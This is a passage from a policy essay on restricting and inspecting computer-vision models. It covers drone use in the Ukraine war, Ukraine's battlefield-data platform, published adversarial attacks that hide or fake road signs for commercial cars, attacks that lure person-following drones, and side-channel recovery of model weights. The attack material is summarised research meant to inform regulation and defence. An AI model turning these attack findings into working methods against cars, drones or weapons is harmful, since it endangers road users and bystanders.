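Restricting a popular model mostly burdens lawful users. If 50,000 of them each lost one day to identity checks on the street-scene detector, they would lose about 137 years in total, while hostile actors would lose no time. If 20 lawful customers for the military detector each waited an extra four weeks for a licence, they would lose 80 weeks in total, a delay a government could reasonably accept to hold up a hostile small state for most of a year. These numbers are also invented, but the contrast would remain even if they changed a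 lot. A commentary in Just Security similarly argues against export controls on open models in general, saying that identity checks would end open access and probably hold back domestic innovation while doing little about foreign risks.

### What the armies in Ukraine use

The war in Ukraine is the best available evidence of how easily armed forces can get vision models, because both armies have spent years trying to put them on cheap drones, partly to overcome radio jamming.

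*Smart weapons*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that the country's forces use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, and that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have such capabilities.

Those counts are good evidence that many organisations can obtain the technology, but weaker evidence of its military importance, because one system might be on thousands of drones and another on a dozen. The ministry is also looking for foreign partners, which gives it a reason to advertise the industry.

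Outside researchers were more cautious, though their assessments are older. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on interviews with Ukrainian military officials and drone manufacturers. It found that Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. It also concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, mainly because the technology wasn't good enough.

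The Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, agreed. Its report *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither army was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. After almost two years of tests, one Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said drones had trouble following moving targets.

This is hard to reconcile with figures in the CSIS study, which puts the success rate of drone strikes at 10 to 20 per cent without automatic guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. Some of the people CSIS interviewed sell these systems, which might explain part of the difference. Success also depends on the drone, the target and the jamming, so a system could do very well on some missions and poorly on others.

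### Who chooses the target

Most of the drones in these reports are not autonomous weapons, because a person chooses the target. The ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and attacking a target, even when software finds it. CSIS likewise found that attack decisions remained with people. The exceptions come from tests and trials:

| What the vision model does | Who chooses the target | Reported use |
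|---|---|---|
| Finds possible targets in video | A person, who checks the results | Ukraine's system for analysing drone footage |
| Follows a target during the final approach | A person, before the drone takes over | Both armies |
| Finds and selects a target | The machine | A Russian drone in tests; a Ukrainian drone in trials |

The Russian drone flies in groups of two to six. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in May 2025, and the drone reportedly selected targets without an operator approving the strike. That month, the Ukrainian government announced a drone that could find targets by itself and attack them with two smaller drones. The institute said it was unclear how effective or autonomous the Ukrainian system was. Such claims are difficult to verify from outside because a drone that chose its own target may behave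 just like one whose operator chose the target a minute earlier.

A rule covering only autonomous weapons would therefore have missed nearly all the vision-guided drones that either army was using, and extending it to those drones would also have restricted Ukraine's defence.

### What Russia fields

Russian forces began using machine vision on the Lancet-3 attack drone in the second half of 2023, but it was unreliable. Footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle, then turn aside and hit a pile of debris, and Western experts doubted how well the system could recognise objects.

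In May 2025 Russian developers announced mass production of another attack drone, the Tyuvik. After an operator chooses a target, the drone is supposed to reach it without satellite navigation or a link to its pilot. Ukrainian officials also reported seeing more Russian drones with AI that month. These reports are 18 months old, and Russia may have advanced a great deal since.

Ukraine demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024, less than a year after Russia's machine-vision version of the Lancet-3 appeared. This suggests that a country with many engineers can develop a substitute within months, though Ukraine had already started work when the Russian drone appeared.

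Volunteer groups on both sides of the war in Ukraine are better evidence of what small actors can do than either army. Cranny-Evans writes in *Combat use of AI in Ukraine* that volunteers developed the Russian Gadfly, whose AI homing was publicly displayed in summer 2023, and the Ukrainian Saker, which can find and identify targets. Such groups may have to rely on commercially available algorithms and a few specialists, which can slow their work. But these volunteers had an army willing to try their products and report back. An armed group hiding from a government would have a harder time, so its delay could be much longer.

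Both armies could easily get ordinary vision models, so the war can show what they still lacked despite having that access. Nobody tried to keep the models from them, so the war provides no evidence of how well such a restriction would have worked.

### What was scarce

Models were not the main shortage for Ukrainian engineers. CSIS found that they saved time and money by building on open-source vision software and existing models. They preferred small models for particular jobs, because these run on cheap computers and developers can retrain them quickly. The American company Skydio developed its tracking software for consumer drones that followed athletes, and later adapted it for military use.

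In 2022 labelled battlefield images were scarce, and no commercial product could analyse drone footage and classify Russian equipment, so a volunteer team called Avengers, later part of Ukraine's defence ministry, began to build one. The team first used footage from cameras along major roads. When Russian troops withdrew from northern Ukraine, the cameras recorded much less of them, and models trained on that footage became less useful.

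The team switched to drone footage, which showed objects from other angles and at other sizes. The ministry did not have enough staff to label it, so volunteers and private companies helped. The team wrote common labelling rules and set aside pictures to test the models, including some of camouflaged and partly hidden vehicles. An army that downloads a detector does not get the labelled footage, the labelling rules or the test pictures.

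Developers do not always need private data, though. The Ukrainian company ZIR trained its model on openly available data to recognise infantry, civilian cars and several kinds of military vehicle. CSIS describes the system but gives no independent test of its accuracy, so it is unclear how much worse it is than a model trained on the ministry's images. Restricting battlefield data may delay good performance but still leave developers able to build a usable product.

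Images also go out of date as equipment and camouflage change. Zvook, a Ukrainian network that recognises drones by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type and can then update all its sensors remotely. Images vary more than engine noise, so a vision model might take longer. Unlike the buyer of a single dataset, an army with sensors already in place can keep collecting examples.

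Some other inputs were harder to get than a model:

- Small computers for drones were cheap, but Ukraine depended on foreign suppliers. One company's guidance module, with camera, computer and software, cost about $50 to $100, yet CSIS reports that China had banned sales of important drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine.
- Computing power for training was in short supply in Ukraine, according to the Institute for the Study of War.
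- Cameras limited what even a good model could do. The manufacturer who called the technology raw also said that cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away.
- Engineers with AI experience were scarce too. Fitting ZIR's system to a new type of drone took from several weeks to a month, because each design needed manual adjustments.

Export controls evidently didn't keep all foreign parts out of Russia, which weakens the argument that a shortage of parts makes hardware worth controlling. Western governments had restricted electronics exports to Russia since 2022, yet the Russian group-flying drone relied heavily on foreign components, including an NVIDIA computer module for processing video. The controls may have made those parts more expensive or slower to arrive.

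The evidence on larger chips is also mixed. An essay in Lawfare argues that three years of American controls did not lastingly widen the gap between American and Chinese AI, which narrowed instead. An August 2026 essay in Just Security responds to a similar argument, saying that controls still cause costly delays in chipmaking equipment, though they can no longer decide which country leads in AI. But both essays are mainly about large models, which need far more computing power than a drone's detector.

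In 2024 and early 2025 both armies expanded production of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, rather than wait for machine vision to mature. These drones need no vision model, because the operator controls them throughout the flight over the cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt. For an army that mainly wants to defeat jamming, cable can be the quickest substitute, and even a perfect restriction on vision models would delay that army only until it had enough cable.

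### Ukraine's terms for sharing battlefield images

Ukraine now controls access to battlefield data, one of the hardest inputs to produce. In March 2026 its government passed a resolution letting domestic and foreign partners use this data to train AI. Euromaidan Press' *AI data for autonomous drone development* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, reasoned that partners would get real combat data and Ukraine would get better systems sooner.

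The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world* describes a platform on which partners can train models without direct access to sensitive databases. The images are labelled, and the ministry keeps adding new ones. CSIS had described an earlier version, in which a drone manufacturer could request footage matching its product's camera and flying height, then train its model inside the ministry's protected system.

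The platform, Avengers Labs, has 5 million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. Most come from Delta, the Ukrainian army's system for sharing battlefield information, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's August 2026 announcement of access for domestic firms. More than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to a separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which focuses on intercepting aerial targets.

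Britain signed an access agreement on 24 August. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes Britain as the platform's first foreign partner. A month later, Ukraine agreed to admit up to 12 British defence companies. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the data will not leave the protected system. Denmark followed in November with a letter of intent on defence AI and data, according to *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access* (Singsit, 2026).

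This is structured access to data instead of to a finished model. Training can happen on Ukraine's servers, so it doesn't matter if the drone later flies without a network connection. Ukraine can also vet each company and cut off its access to new images, which matters when old ones lose value.

The trained model is the weak point because it has to leave the platform before it can run on a drone, and it retains much of the benefit of the images. Keeping the images on a protected server does not stop a company from selling the model to someone else. Preventing such a sale requires contractual restrictions, export licensing or both.

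It is also uncertain how much the images improve a model. The ministry says its own system detects 70 per cent of enemy equipment in video streams, taking 2.2 seconds for each piece, but it gives no rate of false reports. This figure can't be compared with public detectors' scores of under 30 per cent on military pictures, because those scores also counted false reports. Still, Ukraine's partners evidently think the images are worth negotiating for.

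### Control after publication

Governments have fewer options once a developer has published the weights. Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that users cannot easily avoid and where a government can stop them.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks access can be restricted at the point of download. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he proposes banning open models that fail a safety assessment. People usually get a model's weights from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban can apply to all of these companies.

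The usual objection to a ban is that only law-abiding users would obey it. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and other things knowing that some people will break the law, and that a ban would push dangerous models into places ordinary companies avoid. He accepts that platforms and users outside American jurisdiction are a serious gap, and hopes to close it through cooperation with China.

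His argument is fairly good for a very large model that needs rented servers, but much less convincing for a vision model of a few megabytes, which a laptop can run. Once someone has downloaded the small model, they need neither the platform nor a cloud company to use it. Ordinary companies are also not the users a weapons policy is meant to stop.

Whether removing a model works also depends on how quickly it happens. If a company accidentally publishes a detector trained on secret military images and the platform removes it within an hour, perhaps nobody outside the company has a copy. Removal comes too late once many people have downloaded a model. If only one in a thousand of the 600,000 downloads of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models were kept, 600 copies would remain.

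Removing an old street-scene detector would inconvenience students and carmakers while armies kept using the copies they had already saved. The case for an emergency takedown is much stronger when a model is new, rare and clearly military. Hosting companies could prepare for such takedowns without checking the identity of everyone who downloads a detector.

Once a vision model is public, controls work better at later stages, when someone adapts the model or builds it into a weapon. A government can deny access to labelled military images, stop its engineers from helping a foreign army, or restrict finished guidance modules. A foreign army can look for other suppliers, but it cannot copy an engineer's time or a camera the way it can copy a model file.

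### Matching the restriction to the actor

The best restriction against a large hostile state is to keep military images and the models trained on them private, and to keep updating both. The state can collect its own images, so it may be only weeks or months behind, but even a short lead can be useful during a war. Denying the state general detectors would achieve almost nothing. Controls on components and chipmaking equipment may add some delay, although restricted parts still end up in Russian drones.

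Refusing to share images and engineering help would probably delay a small state without battlefield experience the most. These controls are therefore useful against a small aggressor but dangerous to a small country that needs to defend itself. Ukraine's platform offers a way to treat the two differently, since an ally can admit one country's companies and refuse another's without publishing the data to both.

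Armed groups are the hardest case to judge. They may lack the skill to adapt a model, in which case controls on guidance modules and military drones could delay them for a long time, but controls on public models would not. If a state sponsor supplies a group with finished weapons, the group's shortage of engineers hardly matters. In that case, governments would do better to watch the sponsor's shipments than to restrict downloads of models that detect objects in street scenes.

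## Does secrecy make deployed vision systems safer?

Keeping a vision model secret may do little to stop others from building their own, but it could protect the cars and weapons that use it. Someone who has the weights of a deployed model can search for inputs that fool it. Secrecy makes that search harder, but it also makes it harder for independent testers to find the model's faults before somebody gets hurt.

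### How people fool a vision model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The alteration may look unimportant to a person. For example, a driver will still stop at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, but a vision model may miss the sign.

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, explains that a model learns patterns of pixels from its training pictures and has no concept of a stop sign as people do. The pictures may show stop signs in sun and shade and from many angles, but they can't show every way of altering one. Adding altered pictures to the training data helps, but *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) suggests that some of this vulnerability to altered images may be inherent in neural networks. If so, keeping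 a model secret can hide the weakness without removing it.

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate how changing each part of a picture would change the model's output. An attacker without them can try alterations on a real car, which is slow, or design them on another model that does the same job. Alterations designed on another model sometimes work because models trained on similar pictures tend to learn similar patterns and so share some weaknesses. Anyone can download such a model, so secret weights protect a car only to the extent that its model differs from the public ones.

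### Tests on real cars

Between 2017 and 2024, researchers published at least six attacks that fooled road-sign detectors in the physical world with stickers or posters. One from 2018 had a reported success rate of about 64 per cent. The Belfer Center report warned that someone with a little tape could bring a transport system "to its knees". But nearly all the experiments used academic models, and only two teams tested commercial cars, one model each.

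*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these attacks would work on cars sold to the public. The team borrowed or rented four popular cars and put altered stop signs and speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park. They did not have the weights of the cars' vision models, so they designed the alterations on two stand-in models. Combining three published attacks, the two stand-ins and the signs each car could read gave 30 tests, and the team drove each test three times at 5 miles an hour.

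Only two of the 30 combinations hid a sign from a car, a success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks on models whose weights the attacker did not have. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs.

It is tempting to credit secrecy for the low success rate, but the design of the cars also mattered. Three of the four remembered a sign for at least a minute after it disappeared, until they had passed the place where it stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. A fake sign has to work only once. If a car has $k$ independent chances to detect a sign and the attack works on each with probability $p$, then

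$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = p^k \qquad P(\text{fake sign registers}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a car remembers every sign it detects, an attacker hiding a sign must fool it every time, while an attacker faking one has to succeed only once. With ten independent chances, each with a one-half probability of success, hiding works about 0.1 per cent of the time and faking about 99.9 per cent. Successive video frames look alike, so real chances aren't independent and the true gap is smaller. Still, Wang and colleagues calculated that the success rates of some hiding attacks, reported as 50 to 90 per cent, would fall to 6.6 per cent or less against a car with this memory, even if the attacker had the model's weights.

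Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The attacks fooled only one car, which had memory. The only car without memory resisted every attack, perhaps because its model was unlike the stand-ins.

Fake signs have worked much better in tests. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make two commercial cars detect a sign that wasn't there (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). They drove past their altered pictures ten times in each scenario and succeeded 97 per cent of the time, without access to either car's model weights. They counted a run as a success if the false sign appeared on the car's display, so the test doesn't show that the cars would have braked. In a simulator, a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs.

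The 97 per cent and the 6.67 per cent are not directly comparable, because faking a sign is easier than hiding one. But Ma and colleagues also ran computer tests that give a better idea of how much having the weights helps an attacker. An older fake stop sign fooled the model used to design it 98.6 per cent of the time, but averaged only about 5 per cent on seven other models. The newer one scored 82 per cent on its own model and about 83 per cent on seven others. Keeping the weights secret would therefore have protected very well against the older attack but almost not at all against the newer one.

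Results for drones fall in between. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) tried to make drones that follow a person by camera come too close. With the weights of four research models, they got a test drone within 9 metres in every trial, although some trials seem to have started closer than that. Without the weights, only one of their patterns worked on commercial drones. It brought one drone within 9 metres in six of ten flights but never made it crash. It made two lighter drones crash, one in six of ten flights and the other in eight of ten.

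None of these tests shows what would happen on a busy road. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 20 ways to attack a car's perception, finds that researchers still lack a comprehensive evaluation in changing real-world conditions. Fooling one component may have no effect on how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70 per cent of the time but could still fail against the complete driving system. A carmaker can get that kind of protection by combining sensors and checking results over time, and the protection remains even if the model's weights leak.

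### Theft and capture

Anyone who buys, steals or captures a car or drone also gets the model inside it. Encryption can stop them from copying the model file, but the computer still has to use the weights to recognise anything. Its power consumption changes slightly with the numbers it processes, so measuring it can reveal information about the weights.

*BarraCUDA* (2023) showed that an attacker could recover some weights from a small onboard computer by measuring such signals. Recovering a whole model is much harder. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with perfect measurements, which no real attacker would have. The simulated attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to recover the key of a standard cipher, but 5,000 to make a working copy of a simple eight-layer vision model. For a 21-layer model, 200,000 recordings were not enough.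 With realistic noise, recovering even the first layer required more than ten million.

Qaiss and colleagues conclude that exact recovery of a full model under realistic conditions "remains an open challenge". This difficulty helps a company protect its investment but does less for the safety of its cars, because an attacker can search for adversarial examples on an approximate copy, which takes far fewer measurements to make than an exact one.

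Good protection can therefore make theft slow and expensive, but a manufacturer shouldn't rely on it forever. Cryptographers assume an enemy knows everything about a cipher except a short key, which its users can replace. A vision model has no such key. The nearest equivalent to replacing one is to train a new model and send it to every car, but an alteration that fooled the old model may also fool the new one if both learned from mostly the same pictures.

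An army has even less control over what happens to its weapons. Ukrainian forces recovered a Russian drone with machine vision partly because its operator had forgotten to arm the self-destruct device, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech*. These devices reduce the number of drones captured intact, but an army that launches thousands will still lose some whole.

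Captured weapons can also reveal details their owners keep secret. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian specialists examined intercepted V2U drones and found a computer capable of running perception software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drones. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat.

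In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to The Insider, Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage say the drone chose its own target at the end of its flight and had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. They reached this conclusion without help from the drone's maker, but only after people had died.

### What a car regulator can demand

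The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a car without making its model public. Since October 2024, it has been investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires a driver to supervise it. The agency opened the case after receiving crash reports that US law requires carmakers to submit, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It suspects that the system doesn't always detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras, and so fails to warn the driver in time.

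The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes. It has reached the last stage before NHTSA either closes the case or seeks a recall, Electrek (2026) reported in July. On 2 July the agency sent Tesla 24 requests, set out in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). They include the following:

| Material requested | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|
| Video, logs and the planned path for each crash | What the cameras recorded and where the software was steering |
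| Counts of correct and false detections | How often the visibility check misses a problem or gives a false alarm |
| Size of the training and test datasets, including examples of fog, glare and dust | Whether developers used enough pictures of bad conditions |
| Ten random training examples for each condition that triggers the check | What kinds of scene the developers chose |
| An internal document called "Radar Saves Us", with related messages and tests | What staff knew about the limits of relying on cameras |

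NHTSA also asked for a description of the software's logic, but not for the weights. Its definition of a document includes program libraries and all electronic records, so the agency could perhaps have asked for the weights too. If Tesla doesn't answer fully and on time, it faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Tesla can ask the agency to keep trade secrets confidential by submitting a full version of its response and a redacted one for the public.

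This gives investigators far more than an outsider could get, but they still depend on the company for some of the analysis. For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess whether a later improvement in camera processing would have helped the car detect the object. If investigators could run both versions on the recorded video, they could check Tesla's assessment themselves.

Company data can also miss the worst crashes. A letter published by Senator Markey's office points out that Tesla receives no automatic report if a crash destroys the car's communications system, as has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Investigators therefore need police reports and physical evidence as well as the manufacturer's data.

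American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can audit the evidence behind a certification. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened such an audit on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

Members of the public can find some faults by watching the cars. In September someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in school zones and sent links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency is deciding whether to grant the petition. Video can show that a car drove too fast, but not whether the model failed to detect the sign or other software didn't respond to it.

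### Legal review of a weapon with a secret model

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that develop or buy a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty belongs to the state, so a buyer can't simply accept the manufacturer's assurance that the weapon is lawful. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

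Article 36 does not prescribe a method of review, mention model weights or give a state the right to demand them from a company. How much evidence the state needs to answer the legal question depends on the weapon. Field tests may be adequate for a drone that only follows a vehicle its operator has chosen. If a weapon itself distinguishes military lorries from civilian ones, reviewers need to know what its developers trained it to recognise, how often it makes mistakes and which conditions make it less accurate.

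Reviewers can learn much of this without the weights, but they need many test pictures. To be 95 per cent confident that a model mistakes fewer than one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a target, they would have to test it on about 3,000 civilian lorries without an error. Even then, the result applies only to scenes like those in the test, and an enemy may deliberately create different ones. With the weights, reviewers could search directly for the worst cases, as an attacker would.

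A supplier that refuses to hand over the weights could still run the state's own pictures through the model while reviewers watch. The reviewers would have to make sure the version tested is the one the army will receive. If the supplier refuses this too, and reviewers can't determine from the remaining evidence whether the weapon is lawful, buying it would not satisfy Article 36. The state should reject the weapon or restrict it to uses the evidence covers, such as attacking warships far from civilian traffic.

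The best time to insist on access is before signing the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. The contract should also forbid changes to the model without retesting, because an update can alter which objects a weapon attacks. But no outside body enforces any of this. States don't have to publish their reviews, so the public usually can't tell whether reviewers examined the model or only read the supplier's claims about it.

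### Inspection without publication

For cars, the safety argument for full secrecy is weak. The crashes in the Tesla investigation involve glare, fog and dust, not attackers. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction doesn't need the model, because they can take down the stop sign, which would endanger human drivers too. Secrecy can also conceal ordinary faults. Pavlitska and colleagues list the inability to validate or debug a model as a hazard in itself, because it can hide failures while the car is in use.

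Publishing the weights would let many more people look for such faults, but it would also give attackers an exact copy of the model. A carmaker can't fix a fault in a neural network as quickly as an ordinary programming error, because it has to retrain and retest the model.

Letting inspectors test a model without publishing it gets most of the benefit with less of this risk. A regulator or an approved laboratory could run its own images through the current model, then publish the error rates but not the weights. This relies on a few inspectors, who may be understaffed or too friendly with the industry, so governments should also give some independent researchers access.

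Inspectors also have to decide when to tell the public about a weakness. Wang and colleagues informed the maker of the car they had fooled but, under an agreement with the companies, did not reveal the model. That gave the manufacturer time to respond, but owners still can't tell whether their model is the one with the weakness. A deadline for naming the car would be fairer to them.

Secrecy is more valuable for weapons than for self-driving cars, because an enemy has the motive and the money to fool them. If an army published the weights of a targeting model, the enemy could develop adversarial examples without first capturing a drone.

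But if only the supplier can examine the model, the people best placed to prevent a mistaken attack can't check it for faults. Because bystanders can't monitor a missile as they can a robotaxi, military reviewers need deeper access than car regulators, including the weights and training records, though far fewer people should have it. Reviewers should be independent of the unit that wants the weapon and keep a copy of every version in use so that investigators can rerun the model after a disputed strike. They should also test the weapon on the assumption that the enemy has the weights, since it may get them from the first drone it captures.
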